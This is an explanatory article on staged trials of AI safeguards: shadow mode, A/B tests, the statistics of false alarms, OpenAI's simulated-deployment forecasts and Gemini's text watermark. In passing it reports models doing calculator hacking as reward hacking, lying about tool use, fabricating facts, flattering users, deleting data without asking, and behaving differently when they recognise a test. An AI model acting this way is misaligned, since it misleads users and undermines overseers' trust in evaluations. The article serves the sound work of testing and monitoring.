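# Staged trials of safety measures in deployed AI systems

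## How a safeguard moves from idea to permanent use

Safeguards, which companies also call mitigations, are measures that developers add to an AI system, or to the way they run it, to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions, a monitor that tracks what an AI agent does on a computer, a hidden watermark in generated text, and extra training that changes how a chatbot answers someone in distress. Developers often add safeguards to products that millions of people already use. Even a well-designed safeguard can miss the harm it is meant to stop, block a student's chemistry homework, or slow down every reply. Developers usually check for these problems with a staged trial. They introduce the safeguard in steps of growing exposure, measure its effects at each step, and move to the next step only if the safeguard meets a set condition,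 which engineers call a gate.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards into five classes:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to acceptable goals when it works on its own.
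- Detection and intervention covers automated checks on requests, replies or the model's internal state, together with what follows from them: a blocked reply, a closed session, an alert to a human reviewer.
- Access control governs who may use a model and what the model may touch.
- Supporting ecosystem measures are information and tools that developers give to governments and others for their own defence.

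Some of these classes are much easier for a developer to try out than others. A detection filter runs separately from the model, so an engineer can switch it on for one user in a hundred and off again within minutes. Filtering the training data requires training another model, so any trial compares two models that may differ in more than the safeguard.

### Staging a model and staging a safeguard

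"Staged deployment" usually means releasing the model itself in stages. In the Frontier Model Forum's version, a developer first gives a powerful new model to a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, then to verified commercial customers, then to researchers with credentials, and finally to the public. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes "staging the access to the model" among the safety mitigations that a company may use to bring a risk down to an acceptable level.

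When a company stages a safeguard, the model and its users stay the same while the share of traffic the safeguard acts on grows. This makes the results easier to interpret than those from a staged release of a new model. If a company gives a hundred trusted partners a new model with a new filter and sees no misuse, the reason could be the filter, the model or the partners. If it turns the filter on for a random one percent of existing users, it can compare them with the other 99 percent.

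The risk also falls on different people. While a slow model release protects the public from the model, a slow safeguard rollout leaves most users without the safeguard's protection in the meantime.

### The quantities

A handful of numbers recur in almost every trial.

- The base rate is how often the harmful event occurs in ordinary use.
- The catch rate is the share of truly harmful cases that the safeguard detects. Statisticians call it recall. It describes the detector alone: where a human must then review the flag and someone must act on it, the shares multiply, and the whole chain does worse than its first link.
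- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard wrongly marks or blocks.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it marks, rightly or wrongly.
- Added compute and delay are what the safeguard costs on every request, including the harmless ones.

Readers most often misjudge the false-positive rate. In an invented example, a service handles a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. It uses a classifier (a model that labels text as dangerous or harmless) that catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The classifier would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

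| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,089 flags, 90 are correct. More than 99 in every 100 alarms are false, although the classifier errs on only one harmless conversation in a hundred. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, still leaves about eleven false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be true, the rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009 percent. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

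bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

and a tiny b drags the whole fraction down. A company that automatically bans every flagged user in this example bans thousands of innocent people. One that sends every flag to a reviewer needs someone to read 10,000 conversations to find 90.

When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false, so the flag rate (1.009 percent in the table) is a close estimate of the false-positive rate, and the developer can measure it without labelling any conversations. The catch rate is much harder to measure, because the ten missed cases lie among 989,911 unflagged conversations, and a reviewer sampling at random would read about 99,000 of them for each miss found. At every stage below, the developer therefore detects false alarms early and with little effort, but finds misses late or not at all.

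Costs vary with the type of detector. According to the Frontier Model Forum, prompting a general language model to act as the classifier is simple to set up but tends to cost the most per request. A classifier trained for the purpose usually costs less. A probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, adds almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model version. The forum also describes a trade-off between recall and precision, since detectors set to catch more misuse tend to block more harmless requests. To limit costs, many designs run a cheaper check first and send only suspicious traffic to a more expensive one.

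### The stages in order

Bista's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, which uses communication networks and drones as its running examples, describes a typical sequence: offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode, a limited release and full deployment. Safeguards for language models can follow the same sequence with few changes.

**Offline tests.** The developer runs the safeguard on stored examples already labeled as harmful or harmless. This is the only stage where the catch rate is easy to compute, because the harmful cases are already known. The rate may not hold for real traffic, which may look quite different from the stored examples. Offline tests also don't show how common harmful cases are in real traffic (the base rate) or how people will react to the safeguard. This stage includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.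 The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls both singly and together. Single tests locate the weak component, while joint tests can expose failures in how components interact, even when each works alone. Offline tests put no users at risk, and a safeguard that fails goes back to its designers with nothing to roll back.

**Replay and simulated deployment.** In a replay, the developer re-runs recorded situations with the new safeguard in place to see what it would have caught. Simulated deployment tests a whole model in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers sampled past conversations with one model and had an unreleased model write the next reply to each. Both methods use the real mix of traffic, which no hand-made test set matches, so they give a realistic rate of flags or misbehaviour. Neither shows how live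 users would react to the change. Someone who meets a refusal may rephrase, give up or go elsewhere, and recordings made before the refusal existed don't capture this. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that their simulation covers a single turn and may miss both the state of the model's tools and the way user and model adapt to each other. A bad result stops the release, and again nobody is exposed to the change, though replay does use people's past conversations, which raises questions of privacy.

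In **shadow mode**, the safeguard runs on live traffic but only logs its verdicts. The developer learns how often it flags current traffic, how much delay it adds under real load, and where it disagrees with existing safeguards. It doesn't wrongly block users, but it doesn't protect them either. Attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter that blocks nothing, so the developer can't yet tell how well it would catch people trying to evade it. Developers switch off the safeguard at this stage mostly for technical reasons, such as the shadow process slowing the live system or a faulty rule flooding the log.

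*Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a fairly typical case, the introduction of Nous, a tool that checks the actions of AI agents for harm to their owner. The developers ran Nous alongside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days and 30,204 calls. The two agreed on 99.47 percent of calls. Nous flagged 157 that the old system had passed and blocked four that the old system had correctly allowed. The developers then made Nous the primary filter and saw no regressions.

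The agreement figure is limited evidence because two systems can agree by missing the same cases, and comparing them cannot reveal those cases. It is more important to know whether the 157 extra flags were correct. The first author checked a sample and judged that they were, but he had built the system and knew its verdict on each case as he reviewed it. The paper warns of confirmation bias and asks readers to treat the findings as observations of cases, not as a controlled study. A blind review by someone outside the project would have added little expense and removed much of the doubt about the flags.

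**Limited release or A/B test.** The safeguard begins to act, at first for a small share of users or traffic, which engineers call a canary release. If they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare outcomes, it is an A/B test. Bista describes shadow mode as passive measurement and A/B testing as active measurement, and holds that safety-critical systems should usually pass the passive kind first. This is the first stage at which a developer can measure how blocking affects people, through complaints, abandoned sessions and requests reworded until they pass. Users in the test group bear the wrongful blocks, while those in the comparison group go without the protection. The trial can't measure rare harms, because a small share of traffic contains too few of them, or effects that take months to appear. Rollback, the return to the previous version, matters most at this stage.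 Developers do well to set the trigger in advance, such as a ceiling on false positives, delay or complaints relative to the comparison group, because they can always find a reason to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

Under **full enforcement**, the safeguard acts on all traffic, so everyone is exposed to its mistakes. There is no longer a comparison group, which provided the cleanest evidence. Blocked requests and appeals still reveal false positives, but misses are discovered only when someone finds the harm another way. A surge in wrongful blocks or a serious failure should trigger a rollback. Because that rollback has to work, Bista requires tested rollback and monitoring before a safeguard enters this stage.

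Safeguards need periodic review because they can become less effective even after passing every trial stage. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives two reasons this happens to classifiers. A classifier's implicit policy is set during training and may differ from what the deploying company wants, and the traffic changes as usage shifts and adversaries adapt. The paper proposes wrapping the classifier in a thin adjustable layer. A maintenance loop repairs this layer as traffic changes, and retrains the classifier only if the layer can't be repaired with a fixed number of labelled examples.

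Public bodies have begun to expect a routine like this. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state at the start what a safeguard must achieve and against whom, document the evidence, and plan regular reassessment, because new ways around a safeguard appear after launch. According to the law firm Kennedys, providers under the EU Code run lighter evaluations at trigger points in a model's life and reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months. Annual review seems slow compared with how quickly attackers work, so the evaluations at trigger points probably matter more.

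### A trial in which nothing happened

Many trials end with a zero: no false alarms, no incidents. A zero still carries information, and a simple rule gives its amount. Suppose an event has probability p on each trial, and n independent trials pass without it. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

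For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 150 harmless queries without a false alarm, the rule gives an upper limit of about 2 percent for the false-positive rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports the same count and gives an upper limit of 2.5 percent, slightly higher because it uses a two-sided interval with a different formula. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the rate stays constant, and that somebody would have noticed the event.

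Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, ran an unusually disciplined trial of this kind. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that produces daily digests and analyses. Its worst failures were errors that the system turned into fluent, believable text, such as a report of a "platform crisis" that a model had written from captured error pages. Ordinary software tests passed throughout. Wu therefore built an output checker with two layers. Five fixed rules, each derived from a past incident, scan the text, and a language model judges the case only if a rule fires. The software discards the model's verdict unless the model quotes its evidence word for word from the text.

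Wu pre-registered the conditions for leaving shadow mode, writing them down before looking at the shadow data. Any recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the checker had to have either one confirmed catch or a clean window, and quiet days had to cost almost nothing. Wu acknowledged that this was a guard against personal bias, having built the checker with Anthropic's model Claude as a coding collaborator, wanting it to succeed, and being the one who would judge it.

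The first production run alone justified the whole exercise. A rule meant to detect repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately share. In enforcing mode, the rule would have raised false alarms every day. Wu fixed it the same day, before the registered window opened. There were then no verdicts for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026.

By the rule of three, 26 days without a false alarm put an upper bound of 3/26, or 11.5 percent, on the rate of days with one. The exact formula gives 10.9 percent. The checker could still raise false alarms on about three days a month and, with some luck, have produced this record. Even that bound is slightly too low, because the checker applies the same rules to similar material every day, so the days are not fully independent.

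The window provides almost no evidence about the catch rate. If no failure of the relevant kind occurred in those weeks, a checker that was not running would have left an identical log. While preparing to switch to enforcing mode, Wu discovered that the program launching the checker never loaded the setting that was supposed to activate it. Wu also found that automated tests had been writing invented failures into the production history for about two months. On the first day after the switch, the reports labelled verdicts as counting towards quality scores, although the order of two steps in the code prevented the verdicts from affecting those scores.

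The offline tests give better, though mixed, evidence on catching failures. The fixed rules detected all six known failures. Wu also disabled the relevant rule for each of the six and confirmed that the failure then went undetected, which is a good way to distinguish a detector that has nothing to report from one that is broken. But the rules had come from those same incidents, and they caught none of four new kinds of fabrication. They also raised no alarm on four clean texts, though that result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 53 percent (by the exact formula, since the shortcut 3/n is too crude for so few trials). Of the 24 incidents that Wu had labelled, 16 had left no trace in any text that the checker could read.

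The checker went into enforcing mode anyway, through the clean-window clause. That leniency is defensible here because the checker can only alert a person and lower a quality score, and changing one setting undoes the move. Over twelve observed days of enforcement, the checker again produced no verdicts. Wu had promised in advance not to present a lack of verdicts as success, and so reported precision as undefined, since its denominator is zero when there are no flags. A later count found 56 more enforcing-mode records, also without a verdict. Wu didn't add them to the results because the protocol required a new cutoff date to be set before anyone looked at the data. Another reason not to pool them is that the checker gained a sixth rule in August, so it was no longer quite the same instrument.

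### Results with and without the safeguard

A zero can also mean that the model was never capable of the harm. Telling these cases apart requires testing the system with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing both when evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical weapons. Tests of a version that refuses nothing estimate what an attacker could gain by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. Tests of the version on sale give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get through ordinary access, because testers can't try every trick.

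The right decision depends on both results. A model with little dangerous knowledge and weak refusals may be fit for release, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger successor. A model with dangerous knowledge and strong refusals may be safe behind a company's own interface but unsafe as a free download.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) compared two OpenAI models of that time, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A knowledge test alone would have rated the two models alike. The comparison is rough because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards. They instead tested the models' knowledge with questions mild enough to pass the filters.

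Companies had such access, but few made full use of it in what they published. In their early 2025 review, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for o1, while Anthropic reported only capabilities without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

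## OpenAI's simulated deployments: estimating misbehaviour before release

Developers learn little from tests with and without safeguards about how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI uses simulated deployment to estimate that frequency before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* breaks the method into five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
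2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. A grader is a fixed prompt with which a language model labels replies. The share of simulated replies that it marks is the forecast.
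5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

For example, if a user had asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train timetable, GPT-5.4 would receive the same request after the same earlier messages, and a grader would check whether GPT-5.4 invented a search result. The graders have to stay the same because a change in grading could also cause a gap between forecast and outcome.

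Because the method tests a whole model release, it can't isolate the effect of a safeguard that OpenAI trains into the model, such as better responses to people who mention suicide. The forecast also excludes filters outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, states that the simulated rates leave out the other layers of protection and that OpenAI expects lower rates in actual use.

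### The test on four GPT-5 models

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before replying. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded business customers, outside developers' traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of how people use these models. Outsiders cannot check the rates against the original conversations.

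The graders covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material or encouragement to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind to them. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision. The analysis of the three earlier models was retrospective.

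The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on this deliberately difficult set don't represent average traffic, so the researchers fitted a curve relating past test scores to past real rates and used it to make the forecast.

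### Successes and failures of the forecasts

The simulation did best at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across all tracked categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For the content categories of these that the challenging prompts also cover, it was right 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the challenging prompts.

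The 92 percent is 12 cases out of 13, and the 54 percent is 7 out of 13. Three of the six misses from the challenging prompts concern extremism. That test set recorded no extremism failures for any model, so it could not predict a change. The simulation's one miss was a substantial error. It forecast less disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

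A developer learns only after release which rates met the 1.5-fold condition, so the results for changes of every size are a fairer guide to how far it can trust a forecast when deciding whether to release. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 (74 percent) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59 percent). The Decoder left out this condition when it reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly "92 percent of the time".

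The researchers also compared forecast and real rates directly, across 60 pairs of category and release, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

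A selection of those rates, per 100,000 replies, shows how uneven the forecasts were.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

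The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, which no forecast based on the old rate could have done. But it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they increased. It also missed a 2.5-fold rise in replies that foster emotional reliance.

The researchers had registered three hypotheses, known as H1, H2 and H3. H1 was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K cases among N replies, the score is

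−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66. H1 therefore found no support. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

This weakens the case for the method, since assuming no change takes no work. The researchers reply that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that the simulation has a built-in bias that shows up mainly in those stable categories. The figures are consistent with this explanation. Judged by the ratio between forecast and real rate, the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer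 may still prefer the simulation, because a forecast of no change can never warn of a deterioration. But the simulation will raise some false alarms, and the developer can't tell in advance which alarms are false.

H2 was that the simulation would beat the challenging prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The p-value was 0.13 with the original March forecasts and 0.006 with the revised April ones. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value to 0.047. A second correction, to a wrongly copied rate for fabricated facts, made the H1 result less favourable to the simulation. Both corrections weakened the results for the researchers' own method, which is some reason to trust their reporting. They decline to call the H2 result confirmatory, and it's best to treat it as suggestive.

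### Calculator hacking and the source of the error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had run a search, which could mislead users into thinking an answer came from a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit detected the behaviour, so OpenAI would have caught it before release if it had run the audit then.

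The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. It also predicted a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2, when the real rate tripled. The behaviour was already on the list and had its own grader, so the failure was in estimating its rate. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

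The team considered two possible causes. The simulated environment may differ from the live product, or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these, the team had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations after release. The model and the conversations are the same, so any gap between these simulated replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the environment, apart from chance. The team then compared the same simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the environment are the same in this comparison, so the gap reflects the change in conversations.

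The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the simulation through different software from the live service, which they have since changed. If so, that is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. But conversations also change over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

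### The limit of detection

H3 was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 0.003 percent. The researchers derived that threshold from the size of their sample. They assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times among the roughly 700,000 sampled conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5 percent for each kind. The threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

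P[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

With N at 700,000, θ is 0.00286 percent, or about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, and very rarely fewer than ten times.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with H3. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence that it can is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1. A subtler behaviour might occur far more than ten times and go unrecognised. To identify deception, the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning for evidence of its intent.

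Misbehaviour that occurs at a rate below the threshold can still cause a lot of harm. A service that produced 100 million replies a day could show a new behaviour about 2,800 times daily without crossing it. For known behaviours, OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but old conversations may not trigger a failure tied to a new ability. They still recommend red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare dangers.

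### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of simulated deployments is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests than they are hand-written tests. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in use, making the test result too favourable.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. They seem to have recognised the tests by features such as exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". The researchers also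 searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment-test samples and 0.018 percent of real conversations. The third measure was metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, which appeared in 62 to 76 percent of alignment-test samples and 0.12 percent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

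These differences are so large that the basic finding seems secure, but it has two limits. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, whereas an unreleased model has to continue its predecessor's and might detect that the earlier replies aren't its own. The two measures based on written reasoning also miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI researchers reported that explicit mentions of being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of test samples while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable. In one test scenario, metagaming later fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent by release. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had come to act well for better reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

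The same doubt applies to newer results. According to Forkast, the evaluation firm Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, voiced such awareness in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model is aware less often or that it voices its awareness less often.

### Simulating the tools of an agent

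Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the result of each depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

To address this, OpenAI has another language model invent the tool's responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. They then showed a judge, built on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the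 simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. A stronger judge may be better at telling the two apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol itself, acting as the judge, chose the simulated version 42 percent of the time.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more useful test than checking whether continuations look real, because realistic continuations can still contain the wrong amount of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates.

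OpenAI has since used this version before releases. It grades misaligned actions by severity, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how staff actually used the model. This tested a forecast about agents against real use, though only within the company. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

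### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't run the method on ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll work on the OpenAI project, so they could compare the results with real rates.

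WildChat worked better as a substitute for recent ChatGPT conversations than its age would suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations predate the model by more than a year. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

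The approach gives poor estimates of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in those categories as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

They also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, the resulting ranking matched Petri's almost perfectly. The authors point out that Petri's scores may largely reflect everyday faults instead of the serious ones it targets, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

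### Use in later releases

In April 2026 the GPT-5.5 System Card still described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. One suspected source of bias was that personal details had been removed from the conversations, which may make the grader see fabricated facts where there are none. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed its reporting of forecasts to compare simulations of the old and new models on the same conversations, so that biases common to both largely cancel out. It also measures the quality of the simulation beforehand by having the old model repeat its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

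The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol included a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. OpenAI judged the absolute rate low enough and released the model. It selected this and other changes using a significance level of 0.1 with no correction for the number of categories, so about two in a set of 20 would appear significant by chance. The simulation also showed no calculator hacking, but this result warrants some caution until OpenAI publishes the rate in actual use, given the 21-fold underestimate for GPT-5.4.

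The fifth step, the check after release, has been the hardest to keep up. OpenAI changed the simulation so much after the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible. It says it will prioritise making such comparisons possible in future system cards.

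## Two tests on live users: Gemini's text watermark and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test on live users can show how people react to a change, which simulated deployment can't. Google DeepMind ran one before adding a hidden watermark to the text that its chatbot Gemini writes, and OpenAI ran one before releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Both companies looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, found no cause for concern, and went ahead. Google kept its watermark, but OpenAI withdrew its update within days because ChatGPT had begun to flatter people.

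### How the watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random draw picks one. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark that changes only this draw. The software uses a secret key and the last four tokens to give each candidate token several scores of 0 or 1, which look random to anyone without the key. It then draws a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities, eight in the paper's worked example, and pairs them off. From each pair, it keeps the candidate with the higher first score, breaking ties at random. It compares the four winners in pairs on their second scores and the last two on their third, and the final winner becomes the next token. The researchers generally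 used 30 rounds in their experiments.

Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and average them over the T tokens of a text and the m rounds of the tournament:

Score = (1/mT) × (sum of all the tokens' scores in all rounds)

Ordinary text averages about one half, and watermarked text averages more. The gap is easier to see in longer texts, and it is smaller when the model has few plausible continuations. If only one continuation makes sense, nearly all the candidates are the same token, so the tournament barely raises the average.

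The watermark should not reduce text quality, because the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. When two different tokens meet, each is equally likely to have the higher score, averaged over all possible random seeds. Matches with more than two competitors produce a stronger watermark but damage the text somewhat. Google chose the two-competitor version for Gemini, although it is known to make separate replies vary somewhat less from one another.

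### The live experiment

A watermark can't run in shadow mode because it works by changing the words that users read, so Google had to test it on live replies. Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a model with the watermark and an equivalent number to the same model without it. Because queries were assigned at random, the two groups should have differed only in the watermark, apart from chance differences. The researchers analysed about 20 million responses across both groups.

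The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates were both calculated as shares of all user ratings. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower. If the two rates really have the same denominator, they add up to 100 percent, so one must rise by exactly as much as the other falls. Rounding could explain the mismatch, which is too small to matter much.

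The researchers found neither difference statistically significant and concluded that the effect on quality was negligible. That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of significance alone, because a non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and data from a very small trial are compatible with almost any effect. To support the claim that a new version is no worse than the old one, a developer needs a non-inferiority test. The developer chooses in advance the largest loss it would accept, called the margin δ, and checks whether the data rule out a larger loss.

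Let p₁ be the thumbs-up share with the watermark and p₀ the share without it, from n₁ and n₀ ratings. The observed difference is d = p₁ − p₀, and its standard error is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from d − 1.96 × SE to d + 1.96 × SE. Only the lower end matters here, and the watermark passes if

d − 1.96 × SE > −δ

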